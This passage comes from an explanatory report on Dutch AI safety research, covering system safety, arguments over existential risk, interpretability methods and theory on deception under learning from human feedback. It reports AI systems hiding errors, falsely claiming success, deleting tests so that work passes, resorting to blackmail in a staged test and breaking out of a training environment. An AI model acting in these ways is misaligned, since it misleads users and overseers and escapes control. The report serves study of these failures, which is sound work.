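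Dobbe also wrote that AI systems played a central role in the harm, which overstates their part in it. His own method points instead to the repayment rule, because the hazard was that a family could have to repay everything after a small mistake, no matter how officials had selected that family. The case is a good example of the value of system safety, though Dobbe did not quite use it that way.

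The approach has support elsewhere. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, complain that attention is shifting from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", when they think it should shift the other way. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common measure of a model's accuracy, examines earlier technological disasters for lessons and cites several of Dobbe's papers.

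### Does the case for existential risk use "intelligence" in two senses?

Philosophers in Eindhoven asked whether the danger that worries the campaigners follows from their premises at all. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would be unable to control it.
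2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
3. Superintelligent AI is therefore an existential risk.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think "intelligence" changes meaning between them, in which case the conclusion does not follow. In the first, it means general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities at a higher level. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal.

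They argue that using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout does not help. People with general intelligence can ask whether a goal is worth having, and sometimes they change it. A superintelligence with all human abilities should be able to do this too, so it is no longer obvious that it could have any goal. Purely instrumental intelligence fits the second premise but makes the first doubtful. For example, AlphaZero plays chess far better than any human but threatens nobody, because it has no information about anything beyond the board.

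A game-playing machine would have to consider more than the game to become dangerous. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program that realises it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing everybody would improve its chances. They ask why a machine capable of these thoughts could not also think that some things are more important than winning at Go. The limit on which thoughts it can have seems arbitrary.

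They consider two ways to rescue the argument. The first is that no goal is better than any other, so the machine has nothing to discover. But then people who warn of extinction could call it bad only by their own standards. The second is that the machine might see what is right but have no motivation to do it, which they think needs much more argument. Cannon also introduced the paper in a LessWrong post, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, and invited readers there, many of whom believe in the risk, to find mistakes.

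The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips can consider whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal, but its only standard for comparing the two is the number of paperclips. By that standard, changing its goal is nearly always a mistake. It might switch if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip otherwise, but it would do so to save the paperclips, not because it had concluded that the new goal was morally better.

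Häggström admits that his reply could fail if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent being could discover them, and knowing them would compel it to act on them. He is sceptical, but thinks the possibility should lower our estimate of the risk without bringing it to zero. Someone who would otherwise put the risk at 10%, and who gives this possibility a 30% chance, would still put the risk at 7%. This reduction also assumes that the moral truths favour keeping humans alive.

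In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung gives the simplest reply, that orthogonality separates intelligence from final goals, not from skill at moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write excellent papers on ethics and not care about their conclusions. Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without feeling some motivation to avoid it. Dung answers that, on this view, a machine that calls killing wrong and then kills everyone has not made a sincere judgement, but it would be no less dangerous.

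Dung also points out that developers who train AI with reinforcement learning can choose almost any reward. The system becomes good at collecting it, even if this means steering in circles in a video game. Whether training with just any reward could produce very broad abilities remains an open question.

Dung's distinction is hard to answer. Müller and Cannon show that a capable system could examine a harmful goal, but not that it would give the goal up, and the case for existential risk needs only a real chance that it would not. Today's chatbots can explain what is wrong with blackmail, yet one of them resorted to it in the staged Anthropic experiment that Laurens Dassen described to parliament. This is weak evidence about a superintelligence, but it shows that a machine can have moral knowledge and fail to act on it. Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental AI could do enormous damage,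 and they conclude that existential risk is worth investigating.

### Can these methods cope with general-purpose agents?

The bottom row of a value hierarchy is difficult to fill in for a general-purpose agent, because the meaning of a value depends on the setting and the developer does not know what the setting will be. Safety for a military drone over empty land, for example, is different from safety for 300 drones flying in formation over a football stadium. A hiring system has one job, but a general-purpose agent might screen applicants in the morning and rewrite the company's payroll software in the afternoon.

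In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, Van de Poel recognises that self-learning systems are harder to control than older technology and more likely to have unintended effects. He argues for "meta-values" to deal with this. For instance, a designer who cannot foresee every use could still require that people be able to notice and reverse harmful changes.

Dobbe (2025) is more pessimistic in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a response to the first *International AI Safety Report*, which defined safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs. He borrows Leveson's phrase "the curse of flexibility" to describe how companies, because software has few physical limits, keep adding functions and patches until nobody understands what it should do. General-purpose AI is the extreme case, and other companies then build products on top of it, even further from the people who know the setting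 where it is used. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron and that many safety-critical organisations should use simpler models instead.

The same distance makes the tracing condition difficult to meet. The developer knows the model and the customer knows the use, but neither knows both, much like the programmers and commanders in the weapons example. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) extends meaningful human control to AI in general and requires people to understand how a system makes decisions, which nobody can yet fully do for a large neural network. The paper also suggests that people can show they acted responsibly by proving that they exercised reasonable control at the critical stage. For an agent, someone first has to decide which stage is critical. If an agent takes 1,000 actions in an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, checking them all takes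 more than eight hours.

An organisation can avoid much of this problem by making the agent less general. It can limit the agent to one set of files, forbid it to send messages, and require approval before it spends money or rejects an applicant. These limits restore something like a moral operational design domain, and the Delft methods then work about as well as they do for other software. The methods are probably most useful to a hospital or city council deciding what to let an agent do.

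They are less help against an agent that gets past its restrictions, as an OpenAI agent did when it broke out of a training environment in September 2026. Dobbe's advice to use simpler models would not have prevented this, because the agent was still in training and had no customer. Stopping the training, as PauseAI demands, would have. The Observatory's treaty relies partly on tests of the model. These tests cannot prove a model safe, but they can reveal hazards, such as an ability to break out. An opinion article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, therefore goes too far in saying that they will do nothing for real safety.

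System safety could still be valuable inside AI companies if they treated the laboratory as the system. The hazard would be an unmonitored agent with a route to the outside world, and engineers could set constraints on network access, monitoring and staff workload without first determining the agent's goals. They would also have to extend Leveson's methods to plan for an adversary, because a capable agent, unlike a faulty valve, may look for ways around the safety rules.

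## University of Amsterdam research on the inner workings of neural networks

The Delft conditions for human control require someone to understand what a system can do. Researchers in Amsterdam have spent about a decade trying to work out how neural networks turn inputs into outputs. Most of them started with questions about language and turned to safety later.

### Reading a network's memory

Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), of the university's Institute for Logic, Language and Computation (ILLC), studied how neural networks process phrases nested inside other phrases. In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, they used arithmetic instead of English because each arithmetic expression has exactly one meaning.

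The researchers' network read expressions such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) one symbol at a time and updated a memory of 15 numbers after each symbol. There are two obvious ways to solve such a sum. The recursive strategy works out the innermost brackets first, so after the 3 its current result is 2 − 3 = −1. The cumulative strategy keeps a running total and tracks whether the brackets have reversed the sign, so after the 3 its total is 5 − 2 + 3 = 6. Both strategies give the same final answer, so correct answers cannot show which one the network uses.

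Hupkes and colleagues looked for the difference in the memory:

1. They ran the trained network on many expressions and saved the 15 numbers after every symbol.
2. They worked out which value each strategy would require at that point.
3. They trained a simple predictor, which they called a diagnostic classifier, to work out the recursive values from the 15 numbers, and another to work out the cumulative values.
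4. They compared the predictions with the correct values.

On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the correlation was 0.95 for the cumulative strategy and 0.52 for the recursive one. The network was evidently keeping something close to a running total, although the predictions were poor for expressions with most of their nesting on the right.

Researchers now usually call this method probing. A successful probe shows that information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. For example, a spam filter's internal state might reveal whether an email uses British or American spelling because nothing has removed that information, even if spelling never affects how the filter classifies the email. A complicated probe may also do part of the calculation itself. Hupkes and colleagues used a linear probe to limit this risk.

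### How GPT-2 picks a later year

To find out what a network uses, researchers have to change something inside it and see if the output changes. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, did this with the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They gave it sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be higher than 32. Across 10,000 sentences, the total probability of the valid years was on average 81.7 percentage points higher than that of the invalid years.

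GPT-2 small has 12 layers, which researchers number from 0 to 11. Each contains 12 attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that processes the information at each position. The team was looking for a circuit, the smallest part of the network that can do the task by itself. Their method, path patching, works like this:

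1. Run the model on a normal sentence and measure the advantage of the valid years.
2. Make a second version of the sentence in which the start year ends in 01.
3. Choose one connection, such as the one from MLP 10 to the output, and replace what it carries with what it would carry for the 01 sentence. Leave the other connections alone.
4. If the advantage shrinks, the connection matters.
5. Repeat this for the components that feed into the important ones, working back towards the input.

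They found that seven attention heads copy the start year to the end of the sentence. MLPs 8 to 11 then raise the probability of later years. MLP 8 mostly supplies information to the other three, while MLP 11 favours roughly the first 50 years after the start, presumably because few events in the training text last longer. Each of the important neurons in MLP 10 raises the probability of some years and lowers that of others. No single neuron does the comparison, but the ten most important ones together roughly compute "greater than".

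The team then fed the 01 sentences to everything outside the circuit. The advantage was still 72.7 points, about 89% of the original. When they instead fed the 01 sentences only to the circuit, the invalid years had a 36.6-point advantage.

This study also illustrates the problem with probes. Removing the year information that a linear probe could read from the attention heads reduced the advantage only to 64.7 points, even though the start years were arranged in order inside GPT-2, which would suggest that the model compares years by their position.

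The same circuit handles some other sentences, such as those about price ranges. It also runs when it should not: if a sentence gives 1732 as the year a war ended and leaves the starting year to be filled in, GPT-2 still favours later years. A tester who tried only ordinary sentences would probably have concluded that the model understands dates. Knowing about the circuit gives testers a reason to try the reversed sentence. Safety researchers hope to find dangerous failures in much the same way, though in far larger models and without knowing in advance which behaviour to study.

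### Testing whether a circuit is faithful

GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its components, so testing them one by one is slow, and larger models have many more. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher now at Google DeepMind, had proposed a shortcut called edge attribution patching. It estimates the effect of every connection from gradients, which measure how much the model's error would change if a value moved slightly:

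estimated effect = (corrupted value − normal value) × gradient at the normal value

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, showed how this shortcut can fail. Suppose the error is zero as long as a connection carries a value of at least 1, and rises by one for each unit below that. Changing the value from its normal 2 to a corrupted 0 then raises the error by 1. But the gradient at 2 is zero, so the shortcut estimates the effect as (0 − 2) × 0 = 0 and would discard an important connection.

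Their remedy is to average the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the normal value. With five points, at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the gradients are −1, −1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is −0.4 and the estimate is (0 − 2) × (−0.4) = 0.8, which is close to the truth. (The actual method blends the two input sentences, not the values on each connection, but the reason it works is the same.)

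They judged the resulting circuits by faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that remains when everything outside the circuit receives corrupted input:

faithfulness = (circuit − corrupted) / (normal − corrupted)

If the whole model scores 0.8 on normal sentences and −0.4 on corrupted ones, a circuit that scores 0.62 has a faithfulness of (0.62 + 0.4) / (0.8 + 0.4), or 85%. The researchers aimed for this level, using only 1 to 2% of the connections.

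The new method equalled or beat the old one on all six tasks. The gap was large for grammar, where the model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". The old method's circuits were completely unfaithful until they included 1,000 connections. But when the task was to choose the right name in a sentence about two people, both methods levelled off at about 60%, while the slower approach of testing each connection soon passed 80%.

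Researchers had often judged a circuit by how much it overlapped with one already found by hand. Hanna and colleagues showed that this can be misleading, because a circuit that lacks one crucial connection may be useless. The circuits for matching a capital to its country and for putting a word in a category, such as diamonds among gems, had an overlap of 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. The category circuit was 61% faithful on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit was only 20% faithful on the category task.

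A faithful circuit reproduces the model's behaviour but may still be incomplete, leaving out components that normally suppress that behaviour. Hanna and colleagues could not prove that their circuit included every important component. This is a serious gap for a safety inspector, because a missing component might be the one that suppresses a dangerous answer, which an attacker would want to disable.

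Hanna later helped write an open-source circuit-tracing library that Anthropic released in 2025. The library traces connections between learned features rather than between whole attention heads and MLPs. This approach depends on an idea about how networks store concepts.

### Features and superposition

Leonard Bereska, who co-founded the Amsterdam AI Safety Initiative in 2023, reviewed the field with Efstratios Gavves the following year. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines a feature as a basic unit of what a network represents, one that cannot be split into simpler independent parts. Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things instead of a single feature, which makes networks harder to interpret. The review gives the example of a neuron that responds to both cats and cars.

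The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. For example, a network with two neurons can represent five features as arrows on a flat surface, with 72 degrees between neighbours. If only feature A is active, a reading along A's arrow gives 1 and a reading along each neighbouring arrow gives 0.31. The network can subtract 0.31 from every reading and set negative results to zero, which leaves only A.

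This fails if several features are active together. If A and C are active and B lies between them, the readings for A and C fall to 0.19 while B's rises to 0.62. After the subtraction only B remains, even though it was inactive. Superposition therefore works best when features are rarely active together. Real networks have thousands of neurons and can fit far more features with much less interference.

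To separate the features, researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It has more units than the original layer has neurons, and it is trained to reconstruct the layer's activity with only a few units active at once. Ideally, each unit then represents one feature. Anthropic (2023) argued for this approach, saying that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding".

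### What the 2024 review promised for safety

Bereska and Gavves call understanding AI systems "a societal imperative", and their review is the clearest statement from Amsterdam that interpretability is safety work. They hope interpretability will help developers notice dangerous abilities before they fully appear, erase sensitive knowledge, and detect a model that only pretends to share its makers' goals.

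They also acknowledge that the field was far from this. Researchers tended to publish their most convincing examples and to study small models under ideal conditions. Some methods for detecting what a model "knows" to be true picked up other prominent features of the text instead. Networks can also compensate when someone switches off a component, which makes the component look less important than it was. A sufficiently capable model might also learn to hide from the methods used to inspect it.

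They warn that interpretability can also do harm. It has already produced ideas for more efficient AI systems, and a censor could use the techniques for deleting dangerous knowledge. A convincing but wrong explanation might lead people to trust a system they should not. They also expect interpretability to help less with gradual dangers, such as an economy that slowly stops serving people, because the cause may not lie inside any one model.

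In 2024 they had little evidence of deception emerging in existing models, apart from flattery and a theoretical result by Leon Lang, another Amsterdam researcher. They suggested practising inspection on models in which researchers had deliberately hidden bad behaviour. Laboratory tests have since produced more realistic cases of deception to practise on.

### Measuring superposition

Bereska next tried to put a number on superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use a sparse autoencoder to find a layer's features, then calculate each feature's share *p* of the total activity. The effective number of features is

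F = exp(−Σ p ln p)

and dividing F by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition. If four features have equal shares, F is 4, so a layer of two neurons has a superposition of 2. If one feature accounts for 70% of the activity and the other three for 10% each, F is only about 2.6 and the superposition is 1.3. Anything above 1 means that features have to interfere with each other.

They used this measure to test whether interference between features makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a model fail, such as an altered photograph that it labels wrongly. If so, training a network to resist such inputs should reduce superposition, but sometimes the training increased it. On easy image tasks with two categories, the number of features as much as doubled, while on tasks with ten it fell by up to 60%. Small networks tended to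 lose features and large ones to gain them.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, also from 2025, seems to contradict this. In its toy models, vulnerability rose with superposition, with a correlation of about 0.99. Both results could hold if superposition makes a network easier to fool but spare capacity can make it harder to fool in some other way, for instance by letting it learn extra features. Developers therefore can't assume that a network with less superposition is safer.

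Bereska and colleagues also found that the measured feature count changes with the autoencoder's settings, so they recommend comparing networks only under identical settings. Within a year, other researchers raised the more basic question of whether networks needed untangling at all.

### Back to single neurons

In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary MLP neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. They built a circuit-tracing method that uses the neurons directly, without a second network that might introduce errors.

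The idea reached a much larger audience in October through an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* re-examines the image network that had supplied some of the best-known evidence for superposition. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata concluded that a neuron responding to cats and cars was detecting a V shape they share. Bereska and Gavves had used the same kind of neuron to explain the problem. Cammarata blames much of the remaining confusion on the old network's design. With ordinary design improvements and no change in size or training data, he found 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret.

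According to inneratom-ai's critical reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), Cammarata also argued that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main function, if each neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately.

Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November. For each word, they kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in each layer's selected blocks and switched off the rest. The model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%.

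That figure came from one model. inneratom-ai tested 23 open models, allowing the same increase in error in each. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. An inspector would therefore have far more neurons to read in the largest model, even if each one were clear.

Other critics thought Cammarata had claimed too much. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

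The greater-than study suggests that readable neurons would help researchers understand a network but would not be enough on their own. Hanna and colleagues could see which years each important neuron in MLP 10 favoured, but they needed path patching to find out which neurons mattered and had to add up the neurons' effects to see the comparison. If the 2026 findings hold, they remove one obstacle to this work and may make a network's circuits easier to trace automatically, though researchers would still have to choose which behaviour to investigate.

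### Who pays, and is it safety research?

The Amsterdam work comes mainly from Hupkes, Zuidema, Hanna and Pezzelle, who all worked on language at the ILLC, and from Bereska and Gavves, who approached the subject from machine learning. Bereska's 2025 paper also had a co-author in Toronto. Master's students have a small interpretability group at AI Safety Amsterdam.

| Work | Stated aim | Support acknowledged |
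|---|---|---|
| Hupkes and colleagues, 2017 | Understand how networks process nested structure | Dutch Research Council (NWO) |
| Hanna and colleagues, 2023 | Explain a mathematical ability of GPT-2 | Redwood Research |
| Hanna and colleagues, 2024 | Find circuits efficiently and faithfully | OpenAI, Open Philanthropy, the Israel Science Foundation and the Azrieli Foundation |
| Bereska and Gavves, 2024 | Help make advanced AI safe | None |

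Only Bereska and Gavves present their work as safety research. The introductions to Hanna's two papers don't mention safety, although AI safety funding helped make both possible. Hanna did the 2023 study in a training programme run by Redwood Research, an American AI safety group, which also provided computing power and travel. His OpenAI Superalignment Fellowship and an AI alignment grant from Open Philanthropy supported the 2024 paper.

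Amsterdam's interpretability work therefore does not easily fit the criticism that such donors divert researchers from real problems. A method for checking an explanation of a model is as useful to someone investigating a biased benefits system as to someone worried about an AI takeover. One of the six tasks in the 2024 paper was about gender stereotypes in GPT-2, such as assuming that a nurse is a woman.

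Work on the subject now extends beyond any one university. The 2024 review had two authors, both in Amsterdam. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a new review of interpretability for AI safety, has 27 authors, including Yoshua Bengio and researchers from Oxford, MIT and Anthropic, and none of them lists a Dutch institution.

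## University of Amsterdam theory on learning from human feedback

Interpretability researchers look for problems inside a trained network. Leon Lang, who received a doctorate from the University of Amsterdam in February 2026, has studied how training can create such problems even when people give honest feedback.

### How an AI learns from people's choices

Developers can't write a formula for a good answer, so they ask people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces a reward designed by engineers with one learned from human feedback, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The usual procedure has three steps:

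1. People compare two outputs, such as two answers to the same question, and choose the better one.
2. Developers train a second program, the reward model, to give higher scores to the outputs people prefer.
3. They train the AI to produce outputs that score highly.

The second step depends on an assumption about how people choose:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

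β measures how reliably people choose the better output. If β is 1 and A is worth 2 more than B, they choose A about 88% of the time. Developers can therefore infer the values from the choices. If they have unlimited comparisons from people who see everything the AI does, they can find the value of every course of action up to a constant, which doesn't affect which one is best.

### When people see only part of what happened

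In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Lang, Foote and colleagues dropped the assumption that the people giving feedback see everything. ChatGPT users, for example, can give an answer a thumbs up without seeing the web pages behind it. Lang was in Amsterdam, and the other five authors were at Berkeley, including Stuart Russell, the main speaker at the Observatory's 2023 debate.

In their set-up, *s* is everything that happens during one attempt at a task, and V(*s*) is its true value to the person. The person sees only O(*s*), such as a log file, and forms a belief B about what might have happened. The apparent value is the average over those possibilities:

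A(*s*) = Σ B(*s′* given O(*s*)) × V(*s′*)

Developers who assume that the person saw everything will mistake A for V, and their AI will learn to make its work look good. Lang and colleagues call A − V the overestimation error when it is positive, and V − A the underestimation error when that is positive. They compare the trained AI with one that behaves in the truly best way, and define two failures:

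- **Deceptive inflation:** people overestimate the trained AI's work by more on average, and its work looks better overall.
- **Overjustification:** people underestimate the trained AI's work by less on average, but its work is truly worse.

Neither definition requires the AI to intend anything. In overjustification, the AI acts like a PhD student who spends a whole meeting proving how hard they worked last week and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

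### A hidden error message

In the main example, an agent has installed a graphics driver, worth 1 to the user, and can now try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. Suppose the attempt has a 50% chance of success. Success adds 10 to the value for the user, and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also add a command that hides error messages. A failure subtracts 6 if it is hidden, because the user would rather know about it.

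If the log shows nothing after the driver installation, the user thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there, for a total of 1, or hid a failure, for a total of −5. The user therefore expects a total of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2.

| | If CUDA installs | If it fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show errors, true value | 11 | −4 | 3.5 |
| Show errors, apparent value | 11 | −4 | 3.5 |
| Hide errors, true value | 11 | −5 | 3.0 |
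| Hide errors, apparent value | 11 | −2 | 4.5 |

RLHF would teach the agent to hide errors, although this leaves the user worse off. The user isn't especially naive. Showing errors would score higher only if the user were more than 83% sure that silence meant a hidden failure.

An agent can even score higher by hiding an error than by partly fixing it. Suppose the agent could partly repair a failed installation in full view, raising its true value from −4 to −3. The repair would score −3, while a hidden failure would still score −2.

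A second example shows why more suspicion does not always help. The agent can install NumPy, a Python library, again with a 50% chance of success. Success is worth 5 and failure is worth −1. The normal log is silent if the installation succeeds. A detailed log would confirm the success, but it annoys the user, which reduces the value of success to 4. The trusting user in the table thinks there is a 90% chance that silence means success, and the suspicious user thinks the chance is 10%.

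| | True value | Apparent value to a trusting user | Apparent value to a suspicious user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install with the normal log | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install with the detailed log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The trusting user ends up with an agent that skips the job and lets them assume it is done, while the suspicious user gets a detailed log they did not want. Lang and colleagues also trained agents on feedback from a simulated user, and the agents switched behaviours almost exactly where the formulas predicted.

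### What the theorems prove

The central theorem, which Davis Foote proved, assumes that the same events always produce the same log, that people choose according to the formula above using apparent values, that comparisons are unlimited, and that training finds the highest-scoring behaviour. If that behaviour is not truly the best, and the truly best behaviour scores lower, the AI must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

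The proof is short. On average,

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

The trained AI looks better than the best possible AI but is actually worse, so people must either overestimate it more or underestimate it less than they do the best possible AI. In the CUDA example, overestimation adds 1.5 to a true value of 3.0.

The theorem allows for cases where RLHF works. In the CUDA example, a sufficiently suspicious user would get honest logs. The gap between apparent and true value would also disappear if people knew exactly how the AI behaved and reasoned perfectly about it. Real people do neither, nor do they calculate averages over every possible course of events. Lang and colleagues expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice as in their model, which is plausible, but they have not proved it.

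Lang then proved what developers could learn from feedback if they knew exactly what people believed. The feedback would determine the true values up to a constant and an "ambiguity", the set of changes to the values that would leave every human choice the same. In the NumPy example there is no ambiguity. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was hiding errors. If the user considers both cases equally likely, the feedback reveals only the average of the two cases' values. The true values are 11 and 11, but values of 1 for showing errors and 21 for hiding them would fit the feedback equally well, and an agent trained on those values would learn to hide errors.

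Lang and colleagues explore building people's beliefs into the training as a remedy. They tried this in four versions of the examples where ordinary RLHF failed. The method found the best behaviour in three, although they attributed one of these successes to luck. They also proved that if there is no ambiguity, a small mistake about people's beliefs causes only a small mistake in the learned values.

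Developers could also let people question the AI about what they did not see, or combine many quick partial reviews with a few slower, complete ones. Interpretability methods might reveal a hidden error inside the network. The simplest advice is to show evaluators everything, but this takes a lot of work when a log has thousands of lines.

### How an accurate reward model can mislead

Fluri, Lang and colleagues proved that a reward model with low error on its training data can still lead to an AI with high regret, meaning it does much worse than the best possible AI. Lang included the result in his Amsterdam thesis, *Mathematical developments in abstract information theory and safe reward learning* (2026).

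A reward model can have a low average error and still make a large error on a rare case. Suppose a coding agent can fix a bug properly, which is worth 5, or delete the test that detects the bug, which is worth −10. Only one in 1,000 training examples shows a deleted test. The reward model scores the other 999 perfectly but gives the deleted test +10. Its average error is 20 / 1,000 = 0.02, which looks excellent.

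Training then makes the agent seek the highest score, so it deletes tests every time. Its regret is 5 − (−10) = 15, and the reward model's average error on what the agent now does is 20, a thousand times what it was before. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) describes the same effect more generally as an "amplification factor" that depends on how far the AI has moved from the reward model's training data.

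Developers can reduce the problem by updating the reward model as the AI changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does this by giving more weight to training examples that resemble the AI's current behaviour, and reports better results on summaries and chatbot answers. But reweighting cannot help if the data contain no examples of deleted tests. It also does not correct hidden errors, because a reward model that perfectly predicts people's choices will reproduce their blind spots.

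### Modelling what people believe

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025), both then in Amsterdam, return to those blind spots. They start from an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If developers had known that the evaluators thought they saw a grasp, they could have counted their approval in favour of grasping.

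Writing down a person's belief about every possible course of events is unrealistic, so Lang and Forré use features instead, such as whether a program is valid, simple or insecure. Suppose an evaluator gives a valid program 1 point and a valid program with a visible security hole −9 points. The hole must then lower their score by 10 points. If they miss a hole in another valid program and give it 1 point, developers can correct the score to −9.

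If the evaluator never notices a hole in any program, the feedback contains no information about holes. A reward model that scores holes highly would then fit the feedback as well as one that doesn't. Evaluators need to catch some instances of a problem, but not all of them.

The correction also requires developers to know which programs have holes and which holes the evaluator noticed. Lang and Forré suggest using a very capable AI's internal activity as a record of what is really in a program. Developers could imitate the evaluator's view by prompting the same AI to think like a typical human evaluator, or by using an earlier, less capable version. They would use the human scores to fit a simple scoring rule to the imitation, then apply that rule to the capable AI's internal activity.

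They had not tested this proposal, and they call the imitation of human beliefs its most speculative part. A prompt may change what an AI writes without changing what it represents internally. The method would also be weakest against new kinds of danger that no evaluator had learned to recognise, a serious limitation for a technique meant for AI more capable than people.

### What tested and deployed models have done

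*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives the most direct support for the theory, because it compared the same models before and after RLHF. People had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program. Training raised their approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were barely more correct. In one test, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%. The models had learned to invent supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people usually run. The evaluators could see the whole output but had too little time to check it, so the problem can occur even when no logs are missing.

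In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT try too hard to please its users, including by validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company began withdrawing the update three days later. The developer Simon Willison (2025) highlighted OpenAI's explanation that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes together weakened the main reward signal.

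Unlike in the CUDA example, where the error was hidden, users could read these replies in full, but they could not foresee how the advice would turn out. *RLHS* (2025) extends the argument of Lang and colleagues to such cases, and holds that RLHF can go wrong whenever people are very uncertain about what has happened or what will happen next.

Agents have since behaved much more like the one in the CUDA example. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 widely used agents and found that they concealed failures and claimed to have done things they had not. Some invented the contents of a file after a download failed. In *AgentDecept* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of quota during a Gmail clean-up and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. Claude Sonnet 4.5 added songs to a Spotify playlist but gave up on the removals, and reported only the additions.

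False claims also seem to be rarer when someone can check them. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 9,876 customer-service attempts by models from eight families. When only the agents could act on the system, they falsely reported success in 44 to 52% of their failures, compared with 3% when a simulated user could verify the result. The theory predicts this difference, but the tasks also differed, and agents made more false claims on easy tasks.

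Missing information is a simpler explanation for some of this behaviour. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10 to 25% of cases after a tool failed. Usually the tool's reply contained no sign of the failure, and adding one sentence to the prompt cut the dishonesty roughly tenfold. Lang and colleagues assume the opposite, that the AI sees everything and the person does not. But missing information cannot explain every case. In *AgentDecept*, the model GLM 5.3 FlashX received authentication errors and still invented confirmation of an Amazon return.

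These agent studies tested finished models, so they do not show that human feedback caused the false reports. A direct test would be to train two copies of the same agent, one on ratings from people who see the full logs and the other on ratings from people who see only its final reports, and then count how often each falsely claims success.

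## Dutch academic scepticism about AGI and extinction risk

Researchers at Radboud University in Nijmegen, the University of Amsterdam and elsewhere argue that nobody can train a human-like AI on examples of human behaviour within a realistic amount of time. They support this claim with a theorem in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024).

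Dutch sceptics make three main claims: present methods cannot produce AGI, talk of AGI serves the companies that sell AI, and talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. Sceptics often make more than one of these claims, but each needs its own evidence, because a company can profit from a prediction that turns out to be true and a real danger can draw attention away from others.

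### An engineer with perfect data

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning and works in far better conditions than any real engineer. Dr. Ingenia has error-free data, can take as many random samples of human behaviour as time allows, and can use any learning method, even one not yet invented. The researchers also grant that the mind works by computation, so a program that behaves like a person must exist. They ask only whether Dr. Ingenia could find one in a reasonable time.

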